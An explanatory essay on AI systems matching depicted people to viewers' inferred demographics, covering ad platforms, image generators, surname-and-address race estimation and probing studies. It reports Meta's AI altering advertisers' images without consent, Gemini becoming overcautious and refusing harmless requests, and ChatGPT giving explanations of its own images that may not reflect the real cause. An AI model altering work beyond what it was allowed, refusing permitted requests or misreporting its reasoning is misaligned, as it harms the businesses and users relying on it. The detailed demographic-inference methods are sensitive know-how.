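# Should AI Systems Match the People They Depict to a Viewer's Inferred Demographics?

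## What it means to adapt depicted people to the viewer

Image generators, advertising platforms and chatbots show users pictures or descriptions of people, many of them synthetic. Many of these systems also hold information about the viewer, such as a name, location, or search and purchase history. Adapting depicted people to the viewer means using that information to choose the race, sex, age or similar traits of the people shown. For example, a system that infers the viewer is an older woman might show her a coat modelled by an older woman.

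Two people ask the same AI assistant to "draw a doctor talking to a patient". Mariam Hussain lives in Bradford and writes half her emails in Urdu. Gareth Price lives in a village in mid-Wales. Neither has told the assistant anything about their ethnic background, and the request doesn't specify any traits for the doctor or the patient. Should the people in the two pictures differ?

Suppose two users, Hussain and Price, each ask an image model for a picture of a doctor with a patient. Their pictures will differ anyway because image models generate with some randomness, so comparing two pictures can't show whether the system has adapted to the viewer. The system adapts if the account changes its default distribution, the mix of people it depicts over many requests when the prompt specifies no demographic trait. A hundred doctors drawn for Hussain would then look different on the whole from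 a hundred drawn for Price. A designer who wants pictures to "reflect the user" also has to decide which depicted person should resemble the viewer, because matching only the patient is different from matching the doctor.

### Viewer, requester and depicted person

The viewer is the person who sees the image or talks to the chatbot. The requester is the person or business whose instructions produce the image or chatbot. The depicted person is the human figure in the image, whether a system generated it or selected it from existing photographs. The term also covers the face, voice or life story that a company gives a chatbot.

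With an AI assistant, the person who requests a picture is usually also its viewer. Hussain asks for a drawing of a doctor, looks at it, and types a correction if it is wrong. But if she wants the drawing for a leaflet that a clinic in Cardiff will hand out, the viewers are the clinic's patients. The assistant has a good deal of information about Hussain and almost none about the patients, so it may draw a doctor who resembles her when the picture should suit them.

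In advertising, the person who requests the depiction is almost never the person who views it. A clothing company makes the request, and strangers see the result. Each viewer sees one version, may not know that others exist, and has no text box for requesting a different one.

A platform between the requester and the viewer can change a picture after the requester has finished with it. Parisi (2026), in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, reported on Snag, a British tights brand that says it never uses generative AI. Its chief executive, Brie Read, said that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had used AI to alter some of Snag's advertisements without consent, making larger models thinner and replacing Black models with white women. Read said that Meta later told her it had switched the feature off for all advertisers. In Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made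 its way into ad creative* (2026), however, a Meta spokesperson said that the company tests AI creative on a small share of ad impressions and that advertisers can opt out at any time. Snag says it had already opted out of everything it could. Nothing in Read's account shows which viewers received the altered pictures, or that Meta changed the models' race to match those viewers.

### Four ways a match can arise

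When the person in the picture does resemble the person looking at it, the resemblance can have four quite different origins.

- Requested: Hussain types "draw a doctor who looks like me", or names the trait outright.
- Stated: Price mentioned last month, while asking about pensions, that he is 71. The assistant remembers this and draws an elderly patient, although he did not ask for one.
- Inferred: Hussain has never mentioned her background. The system guesses it from her name and the language of her emails, and draws a South Asian doctor. Her name and language are proxies, signals that correlate with a demographic trait.
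- Produced by optimisation: a health insurer's advertisement exists in six versions with six different doctors. The platform records which accounts click on which version and sends each new viewer the one that similar accounts preferred.

In the insurer's case, nobody has guessed or recorded anyone's race. Viewers may still see doctors of their own race or age if people with similar browsing histories tend to share those traits and click on faces like their own. Netflix chooses the artwork for its films on a similar principle, as does a widely used Meta product. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* (2025), a page for software developers, describes a tool that makes several variations of an advertisement and shows each account the one its owner is most likely to respond to. The page doesn't mention the traits of any people in the pictures.

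What people can do about a match depends on how it arose. Price can correct a stated age, but Hussain can correct an inferred background only if she finds out that the system has inferred one. A company that decides to stop inferring can delete the field where it stores the guess. An optimising system has no such field, so its engineers would have to measure who sees which face to find out whether anything needs correcting.

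Some products are borderline cases. Meta offers advertisers alternative texts written for different types of customer, and Jon Loomer Digital's *Tailor Text Variations to Personas* lists a few types that the tool proposed, including "busy digital marketers". Meta states in the fine print that these types are not targeting categories. The system guesses what kinds of people might be interested and writes for each, but who receives which text still depends on how people are predicted to respond. The listed types concern occupation, not race or sex, but the same design would work with other types and with pictures.

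The term "requested" is also ambiguous in advertising, because the person who asks for a match may not be the person who sees it. For example, a shoe company may tell its agency to show older models to older customers. A viewer's request is a good reason for a match, but a request from a business trying to sell the viewer something is a much weaker one.

### Locale is not a guess about a person

A locale is a country or language setting that applies equally to everyone who uses it. Suppose an assistant draws doctors to reflect Japan's population for every account set to Japan. A Brazilian nurse in Osaka with that setting gets the same doctors as everyone else who uses it. They may not look like her colleagues, but the system has not inferred her demographics.

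The difference between adapting pictures to a viewer's location and to their race gets smaller as the area does. A country contains people of many backgrounds, but a postcode may contain mostly one, so a system that varies its pictures by postcode can come close to varying them by race. If a company says only that it adapts pictures to "location", readers therefore learn little about which kind of adaptation it means.

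404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized* reports that the ticket seller Ticketmaster ran advertisements showing AI-generated families whose sports team changed from one advertisement to the next, presumably according to demographic, geographic and behavioural data about the intended audience. Putting the family in blue caps for everyone in Los Angeles would be close to adapting to a locale, unlike changing its skin colour by neighbourhood. The reporter was shown an "ethnically ambiguous" family, which is a kind of third option because the same faces could pass as a match for many viewers.

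### Assistants that draw on personal data

Google's Gemini assistant has a feature called Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In April 2026, according to Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana* (2026), Google extended the feature to its image model, Nano Banana 2, for paying subscribers in the United States. Users who have connected their photo library can ask for a claymation picture of their family without uploading anything, because Gemini uses the labels they have already attached to people and pets. A "Sources" button shows which photograph guided the result, and users can pick another. On 29 June, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) announced that all eligible US users could use the feature for free. Users must opt in to connect their apps.

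In most of Google's examples, the user requests the match. Someone who asks for "an illustration of me and my favorite things" wants to appear in it. The prompt "Design my dream house" is less clear-cut. Gemini fills in what the user left out using information about their taste and lifestyle, and if the picture includes a family on the lawn, the family's appearance has to be decided somehow. The doctor and the patient are further from a requested match, because they are strangers whom the user never described. Google's examples concern the user's own likeness, relatives, tastes and home, so they are no evidence that Gemini adapts strangers to the user's account data. They do show that a mainstream assistant can now use a person's mail and photographs when it generates images. The Sources button helps when a single photograph shaped the picture, but it would be harder to build one for an impression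 of someone's background that came from a surname, forty emails and a few hundred searches.

### Advertisements assembled for each viewer

The best-known plan in advertising is Meta's, which The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (Singh, 2025), a brand would be able to supply a product image and a budget by the end of 2026, and Meta's AI would produce the pictures, video and text and choose the audience. Different users would see different versions of the same advertisement in real time, depending on factors such as geolocation. EMARKETER's *AI-driven ad creation could give Meta more control, decrease need for agencies* adds that Meta's data could also support personalisation by age, but this is EMARKETER's inference, not part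 of the plan the Journal described.

Much of the plan now exists in separate parts. In June 2026, Meta presented an "end-to-end" creative tool that was still in testing, with a broader release due within months (PPC Land, 2026). It also said that from that summer its sales campaigns would use a product's title, price, availability and description to assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (TechRadar, 2026) likewise described a system that builds the most effective format for each viewer. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September, an advertiser using Meta's automated suite supplied an objective, a budget, a country and some raw material, and the system decided who saw which version. The automated audience setting treats any age range or gender the advertiser enters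 as a suggestion, but it treats location and minimum age as firm limits.

Advertisers used to choose an audience by age, sex or interest and show everyone in it the same picture. Meta's advice, which Social Media Today quoted, is now to supply many different pictures and let the system find the people who respond to each. Demographics therefore enter the process through the pictures instead of the audience settings. EMARKETER's *Meta launches 11 new AI ad tools at Cannes Lions 2025* (2025) reports that Nicola Mendelsohn, who heads Meta's global business group, said that users respond better to advertisements that match their identity and interests, and that AI allows tens of thousands of variations a day. Meta sells this matching, so it has an interest in the claim about identity. On its call about the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) said that it now considers more of a person's activity,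 on ordinary posts as well as advertisements, when it judges whether an advertisement is relevant to them.

None of this proves that Meta gives Hussain and Price different faces, and some known cases point the other way. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) reports that True Classic, a clothing brand that typically targets men aged 30 to 45, found that Meta had replaced the young man in its best-performing advertisement with an AI-generated grandmother in an armchair. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that Meta's tool proposed adding men for a women's networking group in Montana. These look like clumsy variations, not matches to the viewer. Meta says advertisers are responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. That is reasonable when an advertiser has three pictures to approve, but less so when the system assembles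 a version for each viewer on the spot.

Synthetic people are common enough in advertising to make this a practical issue. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that Resemble AI, which sells detection software, had scanned 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram advertisements and flagged 8.9% as AI-made or altered. Of the fakes the company then labelled, 46% showed a person. The company has an obvious interest in a high figure. It also could not determine where most of the advertisements ran, so its data cannot show whether different viewers saw different people.

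### Personas

A chatbot's persona is also a depicted person. Its name, face, voice and life story together imply an age, a sex and often an ethnic background. The requester is the company that designed the character, even though the viewer types all the messages, and more than one company may play this role. Fortune (2023) considered what would happen if Meta trained Coco, a character linked to the influencer Charli D'Amelio, on D'Amelio's sponsorship deal with Dunkin'. Coco would then reflect both Meta's design and Dunkin's marketing.

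A character with a celebrity's likeness has the same face for every user, but an invented character can change from one user to the next. Liv, another Meta character, gave different people different accounts of its family background. Commercial use of AI agents, where such characters could appear, is growing quickly. More than a million businesses use Meta Business Agent, an AI that answers customers and completes sales on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to company figures reported by PPC Land. The retailer Trendyol counted over 15,000 shopping conversations in its first week with the agent in Saudi Arabia. Trendyol described personalising product suggestions, such as items to complete an outfit. Giving the agent a different name, accent or age for each shopper would go further.

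### Three terms from discrimination law

The law restricts treating people unequally because of certain traits, such as race or sex, which are called protected characteristics. An employer may turn down a woman for a driving job because she has no licence, but generally not because she is a woman.

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a letting agency treats viewers differently because of race if it tells an ad generator to send pictures of its riverside flats to viewers the system takes to be white and pictures of its cheaper flats to viewers it takes to be Black.

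Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. Suppose the agency instead sends the riverside pictures only to postcodes that have supplied tenants before. The rule doesn't refer to race, but if those postcodes are mostly white, Black renters will seldom see the flats, and the agency will have to justify the rule with something other than habit.

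Matching based on inferred demographics is closer to disparate treatment, because the system acts on a guess about the trait itself. Matching that results from optimisation is more like disparate impact, because the rule concerns only clicks. Neither category fits closely. The letting agency's viewers lose the chance of a flat, while Hussain and Price each get a picture of a doctor, produced equally fast and drawn equally well, with only the face different. Neither of them has clearly been treated worse, though that may change if the picture advertises a job at the hospital.

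## How a system guesses who is looking

When viewers have not stated their race, sex or age, a system that adapts pictures to them has to guess from whatever their accounts contain. Hussain's has a Bradford address, a surname, emails in Urdu and several years of searches. Each of these clues would lead the system to guess wrong about somebody else.

### What each signal reveals

A system can guess a viewer's race from their home address, because censuses publish the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. The guess is usually right where nearly everyone belongs to one group, but it is wrong about people who differ from their neighbours. An address doesn't help in guessing sex and helps only a little with age, for instance when it is in a retirement town. A phone's location is weaker evidence than a home address, because people work and travel in places where they don't live.

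First names are good evidence of sex. For most American first names, at least 95% of the people with the name are the same sex, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). First names are also some evidence of age, because fashions change. The most popular names for babies born in 2020 overlap little with the most common names in the whole population.

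Surnames are evidence of ethnic background, but much better evidence for some groups than for others. In the 2020 census, 91% of Garcias identified as Hispanic. The most common English surnames barely distinguish white from Black Americans. *Last names*, an online table of 2010 census figures, shows that people with the surname Williams were 46% white and 48% Black. When a woman takes her husband's surname, it is evidence of his ancestry instead of hers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers only names with at least 100 holders, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that census surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare.

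Someone who writes in Urdu probably has family ties to South Asia, though she could be a translator with none. Many people with Hussain's background write only in English, so a system that relied on language would adapt pictures for her but not for her cousins. Writing style is a less reliable clue than language. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on texts by writers whose ages were on record and whose style didn't fit the stereotype for their age. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Older people often write more formally, so guessing age from formality works on average, but it fails for teenagers who write formally.

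A system can infer a viewer's traits from even a small part of their browsing and viewing history. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini model guessed people's traits from the advertisements they had seen. It chose the right age bracket 41% of the time, against 21% for a baseline that always chose the most common bracket, and its guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. Part of this success may come from the advertising platforms, which had already used their own guesses about people to choose those advertisements. Viewing history also fails when several people share a device. If children watch cartoons on their grandfather's tablet, for example, a system may infer that he likes cartoons.

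Chat history has a similar weakness, because people ask questions on behalf of others. A daughter who asks about her father's pension leaves much the same record as Price does.

Stored photographs show appearance directly, but a photo library includes friends, children and strangers as well as its owner, who is often missing from the photos because they took them. Labels such as those in Google Photos can show whose face is whose, but not how that person describes their own race.

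### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard American method for combining two of these signals is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Regulators use it to look for discrimination when race wasn't recorded. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) how it applied BISG to car loans and other credit, because the law generally bars those lenders from asking applicants about race. An image generator need not use BISG, but any company with a customer list could, and the method's inputs and errors are public.

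The derivation starts from the definition of conditional probability:

P(race | surname, area) = P(surname) × P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname) ÷ P(surname, area)

For any one person, the surname and the area are fixed. P(surname) and P(surname, area) are therefore the same whichever race the calculation considers, and they drop out of the comparison:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname)

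The first term on the right comes from the census surname table. The standard census tables don't supply the second, because they give race by surname and race by area but not all three together. BISG replaces it with P(area | race), which gives the working formula:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

This step assumes that, among people of the same race, a surname carries no information about where they live. The last step divides each product by the sum of the products for all six census categories so that the probabilities add up to 1.

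The assumption is false in many places. The census category "Asian" includes people with Vietnamese, Indian and Korean surnames, and these communities have settled in different cities. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the problem by using state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

Take a woman called Williams who lives in Detroit. The surname table gives 0.4768 for Black and 0.4575 for white, so her name alone is close to a coin toss. In the 2020 census, Detroit had about 493,000 of the country's 39.9 million Black residents, or 1.235%, and about 61,000 of its 191.7 million white residents, or 0.0317% (both counts exclude Hispanic people). The two products are:

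- Black: 0.4768 × 0.01235 = 0.005888
- White: 0.4575 × 0.000317 = 0.000145

The other four categories together add about 0.000068. Dividing each category's figure by the total gives a 96.5% probability that she is Black and a 2.4% probability that she is white.

Her neighbour is called Smith, a surname whose holders are 71% white and 23% Black. The same calculation gives a 91% probability that the neighbour is Black, because the address outweighs the surname. If the neighbour is one of Detroit's white Smiths, the system will guess wrong with high confidence. Where it can, the CFPB uses areas much smaller than a city, down to a census block group. This makes the estimate sharper but doesn't help people whose race differs from that of most people around them.

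A regulator can add up these probabilities over thousands of borrowers without deciding the race of any one of them. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, which uses BISG in this way, notes that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records. But a system that shows a viewer a picture of one person has to choose a race to depict. Suppose its viewers are all called Smith, 71% of them are white, and the system knows only their surname. If it always picks the most likely category, it shows all of them white faces and is wrong for 29%. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the overall mix of faces is right, but the face is wrong for about 44% of viewers.

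### Who the estimate gets wrong

*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2023) compared the method's predictions with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported when they registered. The version tested used surname, census tract and political party. It was wrong for about 15% of voters in each state, but the error rate varied greatly between racial groups. The table shows the share of each group that the method placed in a different group.

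| Self-reported group | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |

*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that predicting North Carolina voters' race and ethnicity from only surnames and geography missed 29.1% of Black voters, 30.3% of Hispanic voters and 36.2% of Asian voters, but only 7.5% of white voters. Adding first names cut the overall error rate from 15.1% to 12.1%, and adding middle names as well cut it to 10.0%.

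The method's accuracy for Black people depends heavily on neighbourhood income. When a surname is common among both Black and white people, the estimate depends mostly on the neighbourhood, and wealthy neighbourhoods are mostly white. Argyle and Barber found that the method misclassified about half of Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest tracts. An advertiser of expensive watches who used this method to match models to viewers would show white models to almost every Black viewer in the richest tracts.

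A second model that used more information about each voter and neighbourhood was more accurate for some groups. In Florida, it lowered the error rate for Black voters from 33.5% to 23.1% but raised the rate for white voters from 6.7% to 8.2%. It made almost no difference for Asian voters.

### Guessing several traits at once

A realistic picture of a person usually shows an apparent race, sex and age together, so a full match requires three correct guesses. Suppose a system independently guesses race correctly with probability 0.7, sex with probability 0.9 and age band with probability 0.5. Then 31.5% of viewers (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5) get a full match. The rest see a person who differs from them in at least one respect, although two of the three guesses are usually right. Adding a fourth trait, guessed correctly with probability 0.8, would reduce full matches to about 25%.

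In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Argyle and Barber found minority women especially hard to classify, probably because women more often change their surname when they marry, so race errors are more common for women than for men. Without independence, the same three probabilities mean that anywhere from 10% to 50% of viewers could get a full match. The upper limit is 50% because the age guess is wrong for half of viewers.

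Some errors also matter more than others. Price, who is 71, may not notice that the patient in his picture looks 62, but he would notice if the system had taken him for a woman.

### How a chatbot forms a picture of its user

A language model can guess a user's demographics without a surname table. It learns from its training text which kinds of people tend to say which things, and these associations can change its answers even when nobody has asked it to guess. Researchers call this implicit personalisation.

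Chen, Wu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes a conversation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is female. The probes could infer the user's age, gender, education and social class, and a dashboard beside the chat displayed the results.

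In tests with 19 people, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The sample was small and highly educated, so the gap is only suggestive.

A trait that researchers can read from a model's activations may still have no effect on its answers. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed the activations towards one category or another and compared the replies. The chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when they set the user's social class to low in this way, it said there were no direct flights. After the same change, a participant who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives received an eight-day one.

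Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, isolated the role of stereotypes using 14,000 templated conversations in which a simulated user asked three open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

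When the user asked directly about their own race or another trait, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers. But when the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama's story included Korean street food and K-pop. A company that audits its chatbot by asking what it has inferred about a user would therefore miss much of what affects the output.

Stating a trait didn't always prevent a wrong guess either. When simulated users gave their gender and then discussed things stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe on Llama indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. If Price says he is a man and then asks several questions about dressmaking, the model may still infer that he is a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by pushing the activations back towards the stated group. For users who had stated nothing, pushing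 the activations towards "no information" worked badly, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, which is a problem for developers who want a model to make no guess.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five open models pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and asked for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed none. One plausible explanation is that the models already recommend to an unknown user what they would recommend to a white one.

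In the conditions with the strongest effects, larger changes in a model's activations came with larger changes in its recommendations. Removing that internal signal suppressed the effect at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. When Yan and colleagues combined two kinds of cue, the shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, so the effects of guesses about race and age don't simply add up.

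All of these probing experiments used fairly small open models that write text, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial systems. But a commercial system's behaviour can also suggest that it infers traits of its user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, refused political requests at different rates depending on which American football team the user supported, roughly in line with the politics of the team's fans.

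Models do not use every cue available to them. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models made little use of the age and gender audible in a voice, although they could adapt to gender when it was stated in words. A model that can guess a trait when a researcher asks may never use that guess when it generates an image of a doctor.

### What ChatGPT drew when people asked for themselves

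In *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, the writer Kieran Snyder describes asking ChatGPT to use everything it knew about her to generate an image of her at work. Snyder is white, but ChatGPT drew a Black woman. After she posted about this on LinkedIn, more than 1,500 people sent her their own pictures. She kept the 1,125 that were made with ChatGPT's new image generator and included an explanation of its assumptions. Her article is undated, but the "new" generator is probably the one OpenAI released in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

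Of these images, 43% showed Black women, nearly all in their thirties, but about 5% of the people who shared images were Black women in their thirties. The 5% leaves out older and younger Black women, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap. About 20% of the sharers, or around 225 people, were Asian, yet only about 15 images showed East or South Asian people.

The users had requested a likeness, so matching them was the right aim, but the system failed. When Snyder asked why, ChatGPT cited her hair problems and her "cultural fluency around bias, authenticity, and respect". That may not be the real cause, because language models are unreliable at explaining their own output. Snyder suspects an attempt to cover up a bias towards white men in the underlying data. This is possible, but her images aren't enough to test it.

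The sample can't show how often ChatGPT made such mistakes, because people chose whether to send a picture, and a startling one is more fun to send than an accurate one. They had also seen Snyder's post, so those who got a picture of a similar woman had a particular reason to reply. LinkedIn users aren't typical of ChatGPT users. Selection can inflate the proportion of errors, but ChatGPT still probably produced several hundred wrong pictures. Many of the people who shared pictures had already given ChatGPT photographs of themselves, which it didn't use.

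## How the guess changes the picture or the persona

Suppose an assistant has guessed that Hussain is a South Asian woman, and she asks it for a picture of a doctor. The guess can affect the picture only if it reaches the image model, which works from a text prompt and sometimes from other pictures. It can reach the model by several routes, and she would see little sign of most of them.

### Instructions and memory

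A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs it, before the user types anything. Many assistants also receive notes about the user. A company that wanted depicted people to resemble viewers could ask for this in one sentence of the system prompt and rely on the notes for details about each viewer.

Willison (2025), a software developer, described in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* how such notes changed a picture of his dog. He uploaded a photograph and asked ChatGPT to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. OpenAI had recently begun summarising paying users' past conversations and inserting the summary at the start of each new chat. When Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary, it included his home town,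 his fondness for pelicans and the name on his account.

A stray sign is easy to notice, but if the summary had changed the face of someone holding the dog, Willison would have had no reason to suspect it. Notes also go out of date. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a picture of herself based on what it remembered, and it showed her wearing a wedding ring although she was no longer married.

ChatGPT users can now see some of the past chats and files behind a personalised answer. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reported the launch of a button that lists them. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and it leaves the list out when someone shares a conversation by link. If Hussain sends the clinic in Cardiff a link to her chat, the staff will see the doctor without the emails that may have shaped him.

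Anthropic's Claude worked differently when Willison examined it in September 2025. It showed its searches of past chats on the screen, so users could see when it had consulted their history, but not how that history had changed the response. System prompts are harder to inspect. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt, but they can't tell whether the text is complete.

### Rewritten prompts

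Image models often receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, explains that a language model automatically revises each prompt before the image model receives it. In the guide's example, the revision adds a "warm, heartwarming style" to a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and describes both animals as cute and friendly. The same step could turn "a doctor" into "a South Asian doctor in her forties". If the language model has also read notes about the user, this revision is the most direct way for those notes to affect the appearance of the person depicted.

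Developers can read the revised prompt in the data returned with the picture, but their users can read it only if the developer displays it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* states that customers who run DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, on Microsoft's cloud can't turn the rewriting off, although they can also read the revised prompt.

Rewriting a prompt can change who appears in an image, even when nobody intends it to. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) used the image model AuraFlow to make advertisements from one-sentence messages. About 70% of the people in the ads looked white and 84% looked like men. When a language model first expanded each message into a detailed description for AuraFlow, the figures fell to 43% and 62%.

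A rewriter could also change the faces in a picture by passing on a surname, without mentioning race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three image models for a person with each of 50 surnames and a person from each of 50 places, 100 times per prompt. For Chen, Kim and Schmidt, the racial mix in the pictures was close to that of Americans with the name. For surnames common among Black Americans, such as Charles, the models drew too few Black people. One of the three, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, drew a smaller share of Black people than the census figure for every prompt where the real group was more than 5% Black. An assistant that added surnames to its prompts would therefore match some viewers much better than others.

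### Language and photographs

The language of a request can carry information that the user didn't mean to give. If Hussain asks in Urdu for a picture in which a doctor is talking to a patient, the verb normally marks the doctor as male or female, and people with no particular doctor in mind tend to use the masculine. An image model may then draw a man, whether it works from the Urdu or from a translation, where a request written in English would have left the doctor's gender open. A model may also associate Urdu captions with South Asian faces. Hussain could see the effect of using Urdu only by making the same request many times in both Urdu and English. If the model responds to Urdu in the same way for everyone, the language works like a locale.

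A reference photograph is a much more precise input. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the people and things in users' photographs. If Price uploads a portrait and asks to appear as a doctor, he has requested the match and can see where it came from. It is less clear what an assistant should do with a photograph he uploaded last month with a question about a rash. It could use that photograph to choose a stranger's face, although ChatGPT did not use the photographs that many of Snyder's respondents had given it. Unless the product lists its sources, as Google's does, only the company can find out whether an old photograph was used.

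### Why no picture of a doctor is neutral

A realistic picture of a doctor, unlike a sentence about one, has to show a race, sex and age. If neither the prompt nor the viewer's account determines these traits, they come from the model's default distribution.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested whom two leading image models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, drew by default in January 2026. He sent each model four prompts that specified no demographic trait, 400 times each, which produced 3,200 pictures in total. Software classified 96.4% of the people as white (96.9% for OpenAI's model and 95.9% for Google's). It classified no one in the Google pictures as Black or Asian.

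The two models had opposite defaults for sex, and OpenAI's depended heavily on the wording. The table shows the share of pictures that the software classified as showing women.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Few users would expect "someone" and "a human being" to produce people of different sexes. The figures for race are less certain than those for sex, because they depend on software that sorts faces into a few categories. Google's model drew noticeably darker skin than OpenAI's, for instance, yet the software classified nearly all the people in Google's images as white. Both companies have since released newer image models, whose defaults may differ.

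Newer models aren't always more balanced, though. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. Across all four, 76.4% of the people looked male and 59.1% looked white. From the oldest model to the newest, the male share was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%. Women hold 48% of American science jobs but made up 1% to 18% of the pictured scientists, depending on the model.

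A developer who wants to correct a default must decide what the right default is. Pictures of doctors, for example, could match the demographics of the country's doctors, its whole population or the world's population, or they could show every group equally. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether pictures of lawyers should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. The choice also affects which models look biased. Of their three models, a version of Stable Diffusion was the furthest from US census figures, but it drew many Asian people, so it would have looked less biased if compared with the world's population.

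Ignoring the viewer isn't neutral either. If doctors followed the pattern that Balestrio found, white viewers would see a doctor of their own race nearly every time and Hussain almost never would, even though the model had no information about any of them. This is one reason some people want adaptation. It is also why you can't tell whether a system adapts to white viewers by counting how often they see white doctors.

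### What happened when Google corrected the default

Google tried to correct a default of this kind and failed publicly. In early February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users were soon posting Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of American founding fathers who weren't white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

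The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said Gemini had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again that August, at first for paying subscribers.

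Many users concluded that a hidden instruction had been adding words such as "diverse" to their prompts, partly because Gemini's replies described one. Raghavan's post confirmed the aim of showing diverse people but didn't quote any instruction, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the effect came from an instruction and how much from training. Either way, users couldn't see the rule and learned of it only when the results were absurd.

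Google applied the same correction to everyone, regardless of who the viewer was, but a rule that matched people to the viewer would cause the same kind of error. If Hussain asked for German soldiers in 1943, it would give her South Asian ones. A request can determine what people looked like without naming a race, and a system has to check for this before it fills in anything.

### Advertisements in many versions

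An advertising tool can make several versions of a picture and show each to a different group. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Size, Many Fits*, built such a system with the Chinese online retailer JD.com, using click records from 40 million customers. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns from past clicks how customers' traits relate to the pictures they choose. The 20 traits on record include age group, gender, marital status and the ages of any children.
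2. For each product, the system sorts customers into at most five groups with similar tastes. Age mattered more for shoes, for instance, and gender for smartphones.
3. A language model receives a numerical summary of each group and writes an image prompt for it. An image model then draws a new background around the product.
4. A further model predicts which of two pictures a group would click on more, and the training pushes the prompt writer towards the winners.

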